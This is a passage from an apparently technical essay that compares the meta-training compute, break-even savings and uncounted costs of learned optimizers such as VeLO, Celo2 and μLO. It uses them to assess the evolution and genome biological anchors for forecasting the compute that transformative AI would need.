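| DiscoRL, Disco103 | 2.2 × 10⁸ × 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.7 × 10²² | Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, all new to the rule | The agent's network and its ordinary optimizer |
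| DiscoRL, Disco57 | 1.2 × 10⁸ × 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10²² | The same, plus ProcGen | The same |
| Lion | 2.6 × 10⁸ × 4.6 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10²² | Models over 10,000 times larger than the search tasks | Learning rate, schedule, weight decay; sometimes the decay rates |
| μLO | 3.7 × 10⁵ × 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | Networks 8 times wider; runs 25 times longer | μP's starting weights and multipliers, which need no tuning |
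| Celo | 8.6 × 10⁴ × 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | Small tasks of new kinds; unstable on large ones | Run length |
| Celo2 | 1.6 × 10⁴ × 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 5.9 × 10¹⁸ | A model of 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger; runs 25 times longer | Learning rate, schedule, weight decay |

The conversion agrees with a published comparison. *Train Small, Generalize Large* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the μLO paper, reports using 0.004% of VeLO's compute, and the table gives 0.002% to 0.004%.

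Optimizers found with more compute did not consistently work on larger models. Celo2 used the least compute and trained a model more than twice the size at which VeLO began to fail. Lion trained language models of up to 7.5 billion parameters, and its search used at most about 2,000 times as much compute as Celo2's, which is still less than a hundredth of VeLO's. *Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that learned optimizers generalize better with more meta-training. That may well hold for a single design, but across designs, how much tuning is left to the user matters more. Much of VeLO's compute went toward an optimizer that chooses its own step sizes, whereas Celo2 requires users to choose them.

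Even VeLO needed a manual setting on the graph network for crystals. It reached a low training loss but did worse than Adam on test data until Metz and colleagues clipped the gradients to a maximum norm of 0.01. It then did better than Adam on both training and test data.

The ratios in the "farthest reach" column also depend on the size of the networks used for meta-training. Celo2's factor of a million is so large partly because its meta-training networks had only a few thousand weights. VeLO's factor is about 20 because some of its meta-training networks had tens of millions of weights. A research group could raise its ratio by meta-training on smaller networks, so the absolute size of the largest model matters at least as much as the ratio.

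### Peak speed and inner steps

For the smallest searches, the upper bound is far above the number of operations actually performed. In Huang and colleagues' version of the Celo2 setup, the inner network has one layer of 32 units and trains on batches of 64 tiny images. With color images it has about 6,500 weights, so each inner step takes around 2.5 million FLOP for training and 4 million for the learned update. Eighty million such steps come to about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of one percent of what the GPU could have done in 4.5 hours, so the GPU spent nearly all its time on overhead.

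A similar count for VeLO came to roughly 10²² FLOP, though its average step is much less certain. VeLO's search was therefore tens of millions of times larger than Celo2's in arithmetic performed, and 220,000 to 490,000 times larger in peak hardware capacity. Peak capacity is the better measure for someone paying for the chips, but arithmetic is better for comparisons with biology, where estimates count operations and ignore idle hardware.

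A third way to compare VeLO and Celo2 is to count inner steps. VeLO took about 140 trillion, by its designers' estimate. Celo2 took 40 million if each perturbation counts once, or 80 million if each requires a pair of runs. The higher count is probably right, because PES, as Huang and colleagues describe it, compares paired runs. On that count, VeLO took 1.75 million times as many steps as Celo2. The batch sizes suggest that VeLO's published total could be ten times too high, in which case the ratio is 175,000.

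Inner steps are a poor measure of compute, however, because their size varies widely. μLO took only 6 to 12 million inner steps, fewer than Celo2, but needed 23 times as many GPU-hours because its networks were up to 1,024 units wide. Each step took about 200 microseconds on Celo2's GPU, compared with 75 on VeLO's TPUs, even though Celo2's networks were tiny. The VeLO team trained many networks in parallel on each chip, which spread the overhead across them.

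### When a search repays itself

Metz and colleagues counted on many later uses to repay VeLO's meta-training. If C is the compute a search took and s is the fraction of later compute that the optimizer saves, the search has repaid itself after training that would otherwise have taken:

T = C/s

For VeLO, C is 4,000 TPU-months:

- If s is 50%, T = 4,000/0.5 = 8,000 TPU-months.
- If s is 5%, T = 4,000/0.05 = 80,000 TPU-months.

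A typical VeLOdrome task takes up to an hour on one chip. At one hour each, it would take 5.8 million runs to save as much compute as meta-training used in the first case, and 58 million in the second. Large models would need fewer runs. The 58 million hours in the second case are about 80,000 TPU-months, which would train GPT-3 about 110 times at the speed a TPU v4 can reach on language models. But GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 350 times the size at which VeLO stops working well, so VeLO can't train the models that would make up for its meta-training in the fewest runs.

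The saving can also come from running fewer tuning trials. For a user who would otherwise give Adam 20 trials, as in the MLCommons comparison, a single VeLO run of the same length saves 95% of the compute, and the break-even point falls to about 4,200 TPU-months. Rezk and colleagues agreed that a fourfold speedup would eventually offset the compute used to meta-train VeLO, but found that Adam with one fixed setting reached all four training targets before VeLO did. A user who cares about training loss and would have used that setting saves nothing with VeLO, and when s is zero or negative, no amount of later training makes up for the compute used in the search. The saving s is therefore an average over users, and it depends as much on how they would otherwise tune as on the optimizer.

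Slower steps reduce the saving further. If each step takes k times as long and the optimizer needs a fraction f fewer steps, the saving in time is:

s = 1 − k·(1 − f)

Moudgil and colleagues measured k = 1.3 for the full Celo2, though they note that it may vary by task. The saving is then zero when f = 1 − 1/1.3, or about 23%:

| Reduction in steps | Saving if steps take equally long | Saving if steps take 1.3 times as long |
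|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −17% |
| 23% | 23% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 35% |

Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours to meta-train. With 30% fewer steps, it would save that much time over 15 GPU-hours of later training if steps took equally long, or over 50 at the measured speed. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter language model once takes about 77 hours on an L40S at peak speed, so a single run could save as much time as the meta-training took.

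For Celo2, then, tuning takes more compute than the search. Memory can also matter more than the search. In four-byte numbers, that model's weights and optimizer state take about 26 GB with Celo2 and 16 GB with Adam.

### Costs outside the table

Each row of the comparison covers only the search, or in Lion's case a few related searches. It leaves out failed attempts, the experiments that settled the design, and earlier human research.

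One paper makes the first two unusually visible. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024), which introduced the OPEN optimizer, reports about 60 GPU-days to meta-train one optimizer on several tasks. The project as a whole used roughly two GPU-years, or 12 times as much:

| Work | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| 15 optimizers, each meta-trained on one task | about 365 |
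| Optimizers meta-trained on several tasks, including results left out of the paper | about 365 |
| Tuning | 16 |
| Grid worlds and ablations | about 15 |

The three multi-task optimizers in the paper account for 180 GPU-days, so roughly the same amount went into results that the paper doesn't show. The total combines time on several GPU models and excludes some work that the researchers could not quantify.

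Celo2 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its published ablations compare at least 14 separately meta-trained versions, which would take 63 GPU-hours at 4.5 hours each. Moudgil and colleagues then tested each version by training a 30-million-parameter language model on 600 million tokens, which takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP. If they tried seven learning rates per version, as in most of their experiments, the tests alone took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly twice the maximum the final meta-training run could have used. Huang and colleagues' search for ELO's two main settings would take about 80 GPU-hours at about 4.4 hours per run, and they tuned more than those two settings.

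The compute omitted from VeLO's total is harder to estimate. Before the full-scale run, Metz and colleagues trained models that used a fraction of its compute. They also tried approaches that they later abandoned, such as training a neural network to predict learning curves so that they could put different problems on one scale. The network made the system much more complicated and worked no better than rescaling the gradients. They trained more than a million models to build the optimizer benchmark. Judging by the histogram of 50 searches, Lion's true total could be five times the published one.

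Earlier human research is the largest omission, and it cannot be measured in FLOP. small_fc_lopt uses ideas from Adam and Adafactor, μLO from μP, Celo2 from Muon, and ELO from whichever expert it imitates. The outer loop also relies on hand-designed rules. The VeLO team used Adam to update VeLO's weights, and Huang and colleagues used AdamW to update theirs. The searches that used the least compute drew most heavily on this earlier research.

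### The evolution and genome anchors

Biological evolution is the usual example of a search that did begin from nothing. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used it in her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. The report estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She derived six estimates from comparisons with biology, all assuming the algorithms of 2020. Two of them treat evolution as an outer search that produced a learner.

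The evolution anchor asks how much computation evolution itself did. Cotra multiplied the number of animals alive at a typical time, the computation in each one's nervous system and the time since nervous systems appeared. In round numbers:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Most of those animals were about as simple as worms. The calculation assumes that AI developers would have to repeat a search of this size, so readers often treat it as an upper bound.

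The genome anchor starts from the result of the search. The human genome holds about 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes, and Cotra took this as the number of parameters that training has to set. The genome proves itself only over a lifetime, so each data point takes about a generation, or 10⁹ seconds, of a brain-sized model running at perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. That makes 10²⁴ FLOP per lifetime. With one lifetime per parameter, a simplification of her method, the total is:

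7.5 × 10⁸ lifetimes × 10²⁴ FLOP = 7.5 × 10³² FLOP

Her median was close to this, at about 10³³. She gave each of the two anchors a weight of 10% and put most of the remaining weight on estimates based on ordinary neural network training.

The parts of meta-training match this picture closely. The outer loop corresponds to evolution, the meta-parameters to the genome, an inner run to a lifetime, and the meta-loss to reproductive success. But the scales are very different. VeLO's whole search used at most about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third of the estimate above for one human lifetime. That is more than nine orders of magnitude below the genome anchor and more than seventeen below the evolution anchor.

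### Do learned optimizers bear on the anchors?

The main reason to think so is that learned optimizers let researchers measure some of what the anchors assume. Researchers can change the search, record the compute and test the result on problems not used in meta-training, whereas they can't rerun evolution with a different population or a better search method.

The number of lifetimes per parameter is one such assumption. Celo2's network has about 300 meta-parameters, and its inner runs averaged 634 steps. Its 40 to 80 million steps therefore equal 63,000 to 126,000 full runs, or 200 to 400 per meta-parameter. μLO has about 2,400 meta-parameters and took the equivalent of 6,000 to 12,000 runs of 1,000 steps, or 2.5 to 5 per meta-parameter. The optimizer by Choi, Maulana and Jung has 37,389 meta-parameters and took only 64 outer updates, because it used backpropagation and started out as a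 form of gradient descent. These figures are what researchers chose to run, and they may have run more than they needed. The ratio varies by several orders of magnitude with the search method and the starting point, and the genome anchor's total varies in proportion to it.

The outer loop also produced adaptive behavior that nobody wrote into the rule, as the analogy with evolution would predict. When Metz and colleagues trained transformers of four widths with VeLO, it took smaller steps on the larger ones, just as people lower the learning rate by hand for larger models. In another test, they gave VeLO the validation loss instead of the training loss it normally receives. Meta-training had not included this input, but VeLO reduced its steps once overfitting began, and the validation loss stopped getting worse.

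The fall in search compute from VeLO to Celo2 is also weak evidence for lowering the evolution anchor. Peak capacity fell by a factor of 220,000 to 490,000 in a little over three years, and dividing the anchor by the same factor would give 2 to 5 × 10³⁵ FLOP. But Celo2 does less than VeLO, and on a language model its learned part improved on Muon's momentum by only 0.0005 in loss. Much of the apparent gain in search efficiency came from work that people did between the two projects.

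Part of the saving also came from testing on small, short tasks, and it is unclear whether a search for a general learner could do the same. Thérien and colleagues observe that an optimizer should generalize if its meta-training includes tasks of every size, but that such meta-training will remain intractable as long as the largest models grow about as fast as the available compute. Evolution tested every human genome in a full-sized brain over a full lifetime, and the genome anchor assumes that AI developers must do likewise. Celo2 avoided this problem for update rules. Its rule was meta-trained on networks with a few thousand weights and worked on a network with 1.3 billion. But update rules may transfer especially easily, because they apply the same small calculation to every weight. A search on small tasks could not select for abilities that appear only in large networks or after long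 experience.

The most serious objection to using learned optimizers as evidence about the anchors is that an update rule is a small part of a learner. The genome also specifies the brain's initial wiring, its senses and its drives. In VeLO's meta-training, people supplied the architecture, the data and the loss, and the optimizer only determined how quickly the loss fell. DiscoRL covers more, because its rule determines what an agent should predict, but people still designed the agent's network and the environments and supplied an ordinary value function. Even if finding one component takes little compute, that puts no upper limit on the compute needed to find the rest.

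The searches for learned optimizers took little compute partly because researchers gave them good inputs, suitable tasks and, with μP, a theory of how step sizes should depend on network width. The comparison therefore understates the compute a search would need without this help. AutoML-Zero, which began with empty programs, gives a rough idea of the compute needed without most of it. At 90 billion FLOP per second for each core, its 137 core-years per experiment come to at most 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 70 times the upper bound for Celo2. The resulting program was only slightly better than a two-layer network, and people had still chosen the tasks and the list of operations.

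For forecasting how much compute AI developers would need, however, the searches that borrow heavily may be more relevant than searches without help, because developers have that help and don't need to start from empty programs as evolution in effect did. The searches that borrow heavily suggest that the evolution anchor is far too high for any component that people already understand well. They provide much less evidence about components that people don't understand, where there would be little to borrow.
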